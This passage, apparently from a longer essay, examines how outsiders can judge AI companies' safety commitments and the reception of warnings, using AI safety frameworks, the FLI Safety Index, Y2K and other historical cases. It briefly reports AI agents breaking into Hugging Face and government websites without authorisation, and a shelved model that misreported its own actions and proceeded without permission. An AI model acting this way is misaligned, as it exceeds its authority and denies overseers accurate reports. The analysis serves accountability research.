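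xAI made a much more precise one in August 2025, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' policies. xAI's safety framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because xAI had published a number, outsiders could at least see the problem and judge the excuse.

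In its framework, Google promised new safety evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company updated a version of Gemini 3, and its score on a well-known reasoning test rose to 84.6 per cent, from 31.1 per cent for the standard model. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the earlier model covered the update. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe. The public could compare the two test scores but had to take Google's word for the evaluations.

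Disputes like these are hard to settle because the companies interpret their own rules. OpenAI classed a coding model it released the same month as "High" in cybersecurity. The company's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability the company had no robust way to test. Two outside experts thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could decide the question before the release.

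A company that judges its own compliance has a reason to be lenient. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that its old rules on pausing had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. If a company never says that a model has reached its danger threshold, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the models were safe or the tests were lenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited.

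A watchdog looks for failures, so its cases cannot show how often companies keep their word. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the US government on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

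Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The paper's summary gives an average score of 17 per cent for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. The higher figure must be a mistake, because with eleven zeros and a top score of two-thirds, the average cannot be more than 21 per cent.

These scores measure published evidence of compliance, which can make a company look better or worse than it is. A company might guard its model weights well but have good reasons not to publish how. Labelling AI-made sound and pictures had the highest average score, 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. The two people who scored the companies initially agreed on 76 per cent of the answers and settled their disagreements by discussion. If each gave a point about half the time,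 their initial kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also had no record of what the companies did before making the commitments. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models could do, but companies tell customers that anyway. So the study shows that companies had published evidence for about half of what they promised, but it can't show that the promises changed their conduct.

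### Promises that change

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each change that affected what the company had to do, he asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would have learned about the change.

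In their accounts, the companies failed to identify 64 per cent of these changes. That figure includes changes they mentioned only in general terms, for instance by naming the topic without saying whether the rule had become stricter. Without those, the figure is 30 per cent. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

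Zhu's results should be treated with some caution, because language models did the first coding and the repeat checks, and no second person independently coded the changes. He also counted a change as a weakening whenever it made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, which raises the share of weakenings. The 64 per cent figure excludes Anthropic's recent revisions of its main safety policy, because the company publishes marked-up copies that show every altered word.

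Outsiders benefit from keeping copies of the documents companies publish. On nine occasions, companies replaced a file with changed text under the same version label or at the same address, so two people could hold different documents with the same name. California requires large developers to publish a changed framework and justify the change within 30 days, but it doesn't require them to list what they changed. Zhu argues that it should. This seems right, because a company can honestly explain why it revised a framework and still leave out most of the revision's effects.

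### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to judge companies' promises and actions together. For the fourth edition, published in July, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

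| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | none | F | F |

The industry was weakest in "existential safety", which covers a company's preparations for AI that could escape human control. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

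The institute is not a neutral examiner, because it campaigns for a pause and its grades depend partly on whether companies promise to pause. It organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. The newsletter that announced the new grades, Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), also included an appeal for a verifiable pause. The institute left the grading to outsiders, but some of them are campaigners too. One reviewer initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and another runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation.

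That history matters more for the grades than for the finding that companies retreated from their pause pledges. Whether Anthropic deserves a C+ or a B depends on how much one expects of a company, and readers who think the danger is smaller than the reviewers do would probably give higher grades. The retreat is much easier to verify, because anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones. Zhu, working separately, also found that most revisions weakened commitments.

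The grades partly reward disclosure, so a company can improve its score by publishing more or answering the questionnaire. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the grades do not certify that any particular model is safe to use. A small fall, such as OpenAI's from C+ to C, may reflect a change in the questions or reviewers as much as a change at the company.

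### Actions and what they cost

An outsider can better judge whether a company has taken a warning seriously when the company spends money on its response, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused some training for two weeks and tightened security. Fortune (2026) cited experts who estimated that the computing power used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, a trivial amount for a company valued at hundreds of billions. But OpenAI also said that the new controls would add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some parts of training. Because that expense continues, it is better evidence that the company was serious.

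TechSpot described the 20 per cent as a share of the computing that the monitored models use when they run, which could be a much smaller amount. It also noted that OpenAI had not said when its slowdown began or would end. Without those dates, outsiders could not tell how long it lasted.

Databases of AI incidents can help establish dates, but their summaries need checking. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an AI-written entry dated 7 August, states that OpenAI had paused development of its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published the same day from information OpenAI supplied, reported that the company had expanded its safety tests and paused only the internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

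### Did the warning cause the change?

If a company does something costly six weeks after receiving a warning, the sender will want to believe that the warning caused it, and the company may prefer to say that it had been planning the change all along. An outsider can partly test these explanations by dating the events, comparing similar companies and looking for other causes.

A warning cannot have caused a decision that the company had already made, though dates seldom prove that a warning caused a later one. The announcement date is usually too late to show when the company made the decision, since large companies prepare for weeks or months before they announce anything. A budget, a job advertisement or an earlier statement may show when the change began.

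A comparison helps to estimate what would have happened anyway:

effect of the warning ≈ change at the warned company − change at a similar company that received no warning

Saeri and colleagues cite a good example from climate policy. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of any trend they shared, such as a general fall in emissions.

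Comparing warned companies with unwarned ones works badly for public warnings about AI, because a viral post or joint letter reaches every leading company on the same day. There are also only a handful of these companies, and they watch one another closely. An outsider can still ask whether companies that faced the same warning acted differently, and what else differed between them.

An outsider looking for other causes of a company's action should consider at least accidents, new laws, customers, investors and the cost of the action. A change that had become cheap or profitable can be explained without a warning, although a warning may have affected its timing, as the NASA panel's report did for DuPont.

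### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

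News reports disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Zeff wrote that the company was scrapping the release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, called it a cancellation, and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. The stories also had fewer sources than their number suggests. Gangwar relied on the Journal, and Zeff and Beaumont both relied on Jain. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) is Beaumont's Associated Press story under another headline. OpenAI's explanation may well be true, but the four stories together are no better evidence for it than one would be.

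The shelving came in the middle of a crowded few months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI reveals that its agents broke into Hugging Face; staff of several AI companies publish their letter on pacing |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows the release of GPT-6 Astra after its own tests |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
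| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 21–27 September | OpenAI releases two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and pauses training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | AI executives are due at the White House; OpenAI holds its developer conference |
| 3 October | David Robinson publishes his essay on OpenAI's culture |

Robinson's essay came too late to affect the decision, though he may have made the same objections inside the company earlier. Coxon's posts came 20 days before the decision, so they could have influenced it. But the posts cannot explain why OpenAI began to hold models back based on its own tests, because it had already done so on 7 August.

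Anthropic is a useful comparison because Coxon had accused both companies, and both had slowed some work before he resigned. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting its safeguards were good enough to carry on. By 2 September it had disclosed a temporary pause in some advanced training because of concern about rogue agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The incidents of that summer explain why both companies slowed down better than anything Coxon wrote.

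OpenAI's other releases are even more informative. The company released Sol and Luna about two weeks after Coxon's posts. If the uproar over him had made it reluctant to launch anything, it would probably have held them back too. Those models may have been less risky to begin with, but the obvious difference is that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed tests of honesty and obedience. OpenAI had also been willing to release a model with dangerous abilities, GPT-6 Astra, when it trusted the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes that model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

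There were plenty of other pressures on the company:

- **Politics.** A bill introduced in Congress in July would make AI companies keep the ability to shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI's president was due at the White House the day after the announcement.
- **Another incident.** OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. This would have been an awkward moment to launch a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions.
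- **Investors.** OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A scandal could have spoiled the sale, though a delay could also have disappointed buyers.
- **Low cost.** GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI still had a new top model to sell.

The test results best explain why OpenAI shelved this particular model, but outside pressure may explain how strict its standard was. To separate the two influences, an outsider would need the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra and earlier models on the same tests, and proof that OpenAI had set the passing score beforehand. If OpenAI had once released a model with equally bad results, then it had since raised its standard, most likely because of the events of the summer.

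Warnings could have had an effect even if OpenAI's explanation is true. According to Zeff, the company's own researchers raised the concerns, so an internal warning apparently persuaded people who could act on it. The tests also exist partly because researchers had warned for years that AI systems might deceive their users. So the staff who ran and reported the tests probably deserve the most credit, and Coxon much less, if any.

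It is too early to say whether OpenAI has kept to its higher standard. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so shelving the earlier model seems to have delayed the company by only weeks. If Astra clearly does better than the shelved model on tests for deception and for acting without permission, that would suggest OpenAI used the delay to fix the problem.

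### A checklist for the sender

The following checklist is a synthesis of the evidence on the stages of reception. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

**After one month**

- Has anybody at the company restated the danger and the request accurately? A polite acknowledgement of receipt doesn't count.
- Has the company named a person who will decide, and a date?
- Save dated copies of the company's relevant policies. Write down now what you would expect to see if it took the warning seriously, so that you can't adjust your expectations later.

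**After six months**

- Has the company changed a product, a budget or a release date, and roughly what did that cost?
- Compare its current policies with your saved copies line by line. Don't rely on its own summary of the changes.
- When did the change really begin, and did similar companies do the same? Check whether an accident, a new law or a large customer could explain it.

**After two years**

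- Has the change survived a rival's launch, a change of management or a bad year?
- Has anybody who doesn't depend on the company for money or access confirmed that it is still in place?
- If the company has dropped the change, did it announce this and give a reason, or did you have to find out for yourself?

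## Does a warning's reception show whether it was right?

A company can take every precaution a warning asks for and later learn that the danger was imaginary, or ignore a warning that turns out to be right. Even so, people often judge a warning by its reception. Some assume that experts and companies know the technology best, so a warning they reject is probably wrong. Others assume that a company that attacks a warning must have something to hide, so the warning is probably right.

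### How much a rejection tells an outsider

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows when either inference would work. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 20 per cent of warnings are true, and that companies reject 80 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones. Out of 1,000 warnings, companies would reject 160 of the 200 true ones and 720 of the 800 false ones. The chance that a rejected warning is true is then:

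0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.72) ≈ 18%

The warning had a 20 per cent chance of being true before the company responded, and the rejection has hardly changed that because these companies reject almost everything. An acceptance would change it more. The companies accept 40 true warnings and 80 false ones, so an accepted warning has a one in three chance of being true.

A rejection is informative when the people responding treat true and false warnings very differently. Suppose a panel of independent experts also rejects 90 per cent of false warnings but only 20 per cent of true ones.

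| Who responds | True warnings rejected | False warnings rejected | Chance that a rejected warning is true | Chance that an accepted warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 80% | 90% | 18% | 33% |
| Independent panel | 20% | 90% | 5% | 67% |

Real experts are more likely to resemble this panel if they have studied the particular claim and gain nothing from either answer. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers before the Challenger launch without any new evidence that the joint would hold, so their decision gave an outsider no reason to think it would hold.

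The same arithmetic applies to attacks. If companies attacked 30 per cent of true warnings and 20 per cent of false ones, an attack would raise the chance that a warning was true from 20 to 27 per cent. But companies probably attack warnings mainly when heeding them would be expensive, and a false warning can be as expensive to heed as a true one. DuPont and Exxon both disputed warnings that proved correct. To generalise from these cases, we would also have to count the mistaken warnings that companies disputed, but hardly anyone remembers those.

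### Warnings that a researcher checked a generation later

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University compared true and false warnings in his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, according to a review of the same name in Resources. He examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed. Mazur chose old cases because scientists had since learned much more about them. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

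The amount and tone of the press coverage had no relation to whether a warning was true. Warnings that journalists or their sources had worked hard to publicise were right about as often as those that received routine treatment. However, warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true if they appeared alone than if the news was already full of other health scares.

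Mazur's signs are only rough guides. Rachel Carson wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and *Silent Spring* appeared soon after two other health scares, so both signs wrongly suggested that her warning was false. Mazur studied only 31 cases, so he could have missed a modest difference between heavily publicised warnings and the rest. His 58 per cent success rate applies only to warnings that became public controversies, so it is not a good estimate for all warnings.

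### The 88 alleged false alarms

The best-known collection of neglected warnings comes from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. Its first volume, published in 2001, contained 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos. In every case, the authorities had received an early warning and failed to act. Maynard praised the volume in a review, *Late lessons from early warnings*, but thought some of the cases were less clear than others. The volume's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

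A collection like this can show that ignoring warnings is sometimes disastrous, but not how often ignored warnings are right, because the editors chose cases in which they were. The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), acknowledged this gap and tried to fill it. One of its chapters, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. It built on an earlier journal article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

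To find the cases, they searched publications and websites for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

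| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
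| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were the cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 because officials wrongly expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop again.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced because they are "few and far between", but their method can't support such a strong conclusion. Most of their 88 cases came from a handful of books and articles, mainly by critics of regulation. Some of these critics had called global warming and damage to the ozone layer false alarms. The low count therefore shows that the critics' lists were unreliable, but not how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary, because a needless rule about an obscure chemical may never have appeared on anyone's list. A researcher would have to check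 a random sample of precautionary rules to estimate that.

The published criticism concerns how the researchers classified cases. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of testing the precautionary approach but argued that "questionable criteria" had led the researchers to label highly uncertain risks as real. For example, Cox said they had sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Cox thought this could explain why they found so few false alarms. Some of their classifications do look doubtful. They listed the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

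The definition also keeps the number of false alarms down. If half of the 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on them, there would be 20 false alarms instead of four, or 23 per cent of the total. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is missing from the four only because no government restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine for their children as a precaution. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

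Experts can also unanimously accept a warning about an epidemic that never comes, as they did with swine flu in 1976. That January, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill, some with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Ford's advisers all voted to vaccinate the whole population. Officials suspended the programme after some 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, because it appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in about one person in 100,000 to 200,000.

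Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly wrong, even with hindsight, because the available evidence suggested that the virus might return and kill a great many people. If a warning gives something a one in ten chance of happening, nine times out of ten it should not happen. One quiet winter can't show whether the advisers estimated the chance badly or were lucky. But one member of an advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, and with hindsight that would have been better.

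### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief who had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001, looked for ways to recognise sound warnings in advance. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy studied experts who had foreseen disasters and been ignored, and called them Cassandras after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their cases included the flooding of New Orleans by Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They derived 24 criteria from these cases, grouped them under four headings and called the set the "Cassandra Coefficient".

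| Heading | Some of the criteria |
|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; it sounds outlandish; a response is available |
| The decision-makers | Nobody in particular is responsible; they have other priorities; the remedy offends their ideology |
| The person giving the warning | Proven expertise; reliance on data; anxiety; an off-putting manner |
| The critics | They lack expertise; they have money or a reputation at stake; they say that now is not the time |

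At an event covered in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke put most weight on expertise, data and a willingness to face criticism. His Cassandras had shown their data to other experts and asked them to prove it wrong, and nobody could. This test is probably the most useful of the criteria, because it depends on whether the argument holds up. Many of the others explain why people ignore a warning, but decision-makers may also dismiss a false warning because it has no precedent or its author is tiresome.

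The main weakness is that Clarke and Eddy drew their criteria from disasters that had already happened. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who correctly predicted a disaster were experts who relied on data, and that 70 per cent of the people who wrongly predicted one were too. Learning that a warning came from such an expert would then raise the chance that it was true only from, say, 20 to 22 per cent. Clarke and Eddy needed a comparison group of similar warnings that proved false. They discuss a few failed predictions, but they did not draw their criteria from them.

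A reader made a similar point in a comment on The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke's summary of the book. The reader said that if he started a blog for every major city and predicted an economic crash in each, he would be right about a few, but nobody should call him a genius for it.

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who chooses shares for a living, wrote in *Book review* (2018) that thousands of people as competent as the analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008 also warn that something is wrong with a company. He ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. He also scored the Madoff case on Clarke and Eddy's criteria, giving a high score to the person who gave the warning, a moderate one to the decision-makers, and low ones to the warning and the critics. On those scores, he would have given the warning fairly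 low priority. Clarke and Eddy would probably have scored the case differently, but their criteria ought to work at least on the cases they came from.

In another of the book's examples, many people warned that Japan's tsunami defences were too weak because planners had overlooked evidence of a huge wave in the year 869. The operators of one nuclear site listened and protected it properly. The danger was real in every case, but only some people were heard. The only explanation Bayesian Investor could find in the book was that the successful person seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

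Clarke and Eddy then applied their criteria to current warnings, including those about artificial intelligence, gene editing and asteroids. Clarke said the people giving these warnings were "very likely to be right", but most of the warnings will take decades to check. At MIT he emphasised sea level, which he said could rise 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even 6 metres between 2017 and 2075 would mean about 10 centimetres a year, more than twenty times the recent rate. James Hansen, the scientist behind the warning, was right about global warming in 1988. That is a reason to take him seriously, but it is weak support for such a fast rise. A fair test would be to score many warnings now, including false ones, and later compare the scores with what happens.

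### The year 2000 bug

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In the 1960s and 1970s, when computer memory was expensive, programmers often stored years as two digits. By the late 1990s, experts were warning that many programs would read "00" as 1900 and that payrolls, power stations and lifts might fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies checked and repaired their systems. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to nearly £400 billion (then over $600 billion), in The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000).

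Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began. As midnight passed in Australia and New Zealand, the most serious failure reported was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. This could mean that the repairs had worked or that there had been little to repair. Well-prepared countries would have had few failures in either case, so the best evidence comes from people who did not prepare.

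In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin used this evidence to argue that most of the money was wasted. He points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and that Eastern Europe did almost nothing. The United States and Australia planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet those countries had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had ignored the problem. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, as they did with other software errors.

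Defenders of the repairs have three main replies. Poorer countries depended less on computers. Software makers sent corrected versions of their programs worldwide, so people who did nothing still benefited from others' work. And Italy had done more than its critics thought. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports that a widely quoted figure of £1.6 million for the Italian government's spending covered only the running costs of the coordinating body.

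Quiggin accepts that the first reply may apply to very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, which had computers everywhere. He also thinks the second reply undermines the original warning. If organisations could rely on repairs made abroad, they did not each have to check their own equipment, and Australia could have saved much of the roughly A$12 billion it spent. This argument is good for offices that used standard software but weaker for banks and government departments, which ran old programs written only for them that nobody abroad could have repaired.

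People who did the work report real faults. In the comments on Quiggin's article *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, a software engineer recalled finding errors that would have affected a company providing medical tests for millions of patients in Queensland. A delay could have ruined samples and held up urgent results. Quiggin replied that the problem had been "a big deal" for large organisations with critical systems that relied on correct dates, and that the repairs had been a success, but he still objected to advice to check microwave ovens.

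The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The warning combined several claims, which should be judged separately. Old programs that handled dates in large organisations did need repair. The fear that chips inside everyday machines would fail all at once and bring down modern society was wrong. The claim that every small business had to prepare in advance was probably wrong too. A US government council reported that over 70 per cent of companies had found date errors before the new year, and that the public had noticed almost none of them. The errors were evidently common, but people could usually fix them quickly.

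Nobody has measured how much of the money was well spent. Australia's official account was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Officials had little reason to find out. Managers could credit the quiet new year to repairs that had been unnecessary, but they would have been blamed for any failure if they had advised waiting. A government could have settled much of the dispute by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and counting how many failed.

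### Was Wiener wrong or early?

Norbert Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment raises a different problem, because its supporters can still say it will come true. He predicted that automatic machines would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He wrote that the average worker would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a blog post from a project on whether people can predict the effects of AI, judges Wiener's forecast naive. More than a million American factory workers did lose their jobs to automation from the 1960s, including 160,000 members of Walter Reuther's union. But national unemployment was about 6 per cent when Wiener was writing and averaged about 7 per cent in later decades, compared with around 20 per cent in the Depression. The post argues that Wiener overlooked how an economy adjusts.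 If a machine halves the labour needed to make sausages, some of the sausage makers can bake buns instead, and people end up with more of both.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and that the share of American men in the labour force had fallen from 87.5 to 70 per cent since 1950. The post's author replied that more men were students or had lived long enough to retire, and that more women had jobs, so automation need not explain the fall.

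Another reader offered a better defence, that Wiener had described what would happen once machines could do the routine work of the human brain, and so far they had mostly replaced human muscles. On this reading, his economics might be sound, but he expected such machines too soon. The sausage makers can move to buns only while people are still cheaper or better than machines at baking them. Horses once had plenty of work, but when engines replaced them there was no other work for them to move to.

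The same reader could not find a date in Wiener's writings, but Wiener's August 1949 letter to Reuther gave a timescale of ten to twenty years, or two if a war came. The Korean War began the following June, and American unemployment averaged about 3 per cent in 1953. It was about 5.5 per cent in 1959 and 3.5 per cent in 1969, so the dated forecast was wrong. Wiener also made a conditional forecast about what happens when machines can do most routine mental work more cheaply than people. That forecast had hardly been tested by 1969, and AI is only now making a fair test possible.

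Saying that a warning was early can be an excuse, since anyone whose forecast fails can ask for more time. The defence is reasonable only if the forecaster can say what has to happen first and what would then count against the forecast. Wiener's conditional claim meets the first requirement fairly well. If machines take over most routine mental work and ordinary people still find decently paid jobs, he was wrong about the economics as well as the date.

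Wiener was right that automation threatened the jobs of Reuther's own members, and for Reuther that was a more useful test of the warning than the national unemployment rate.
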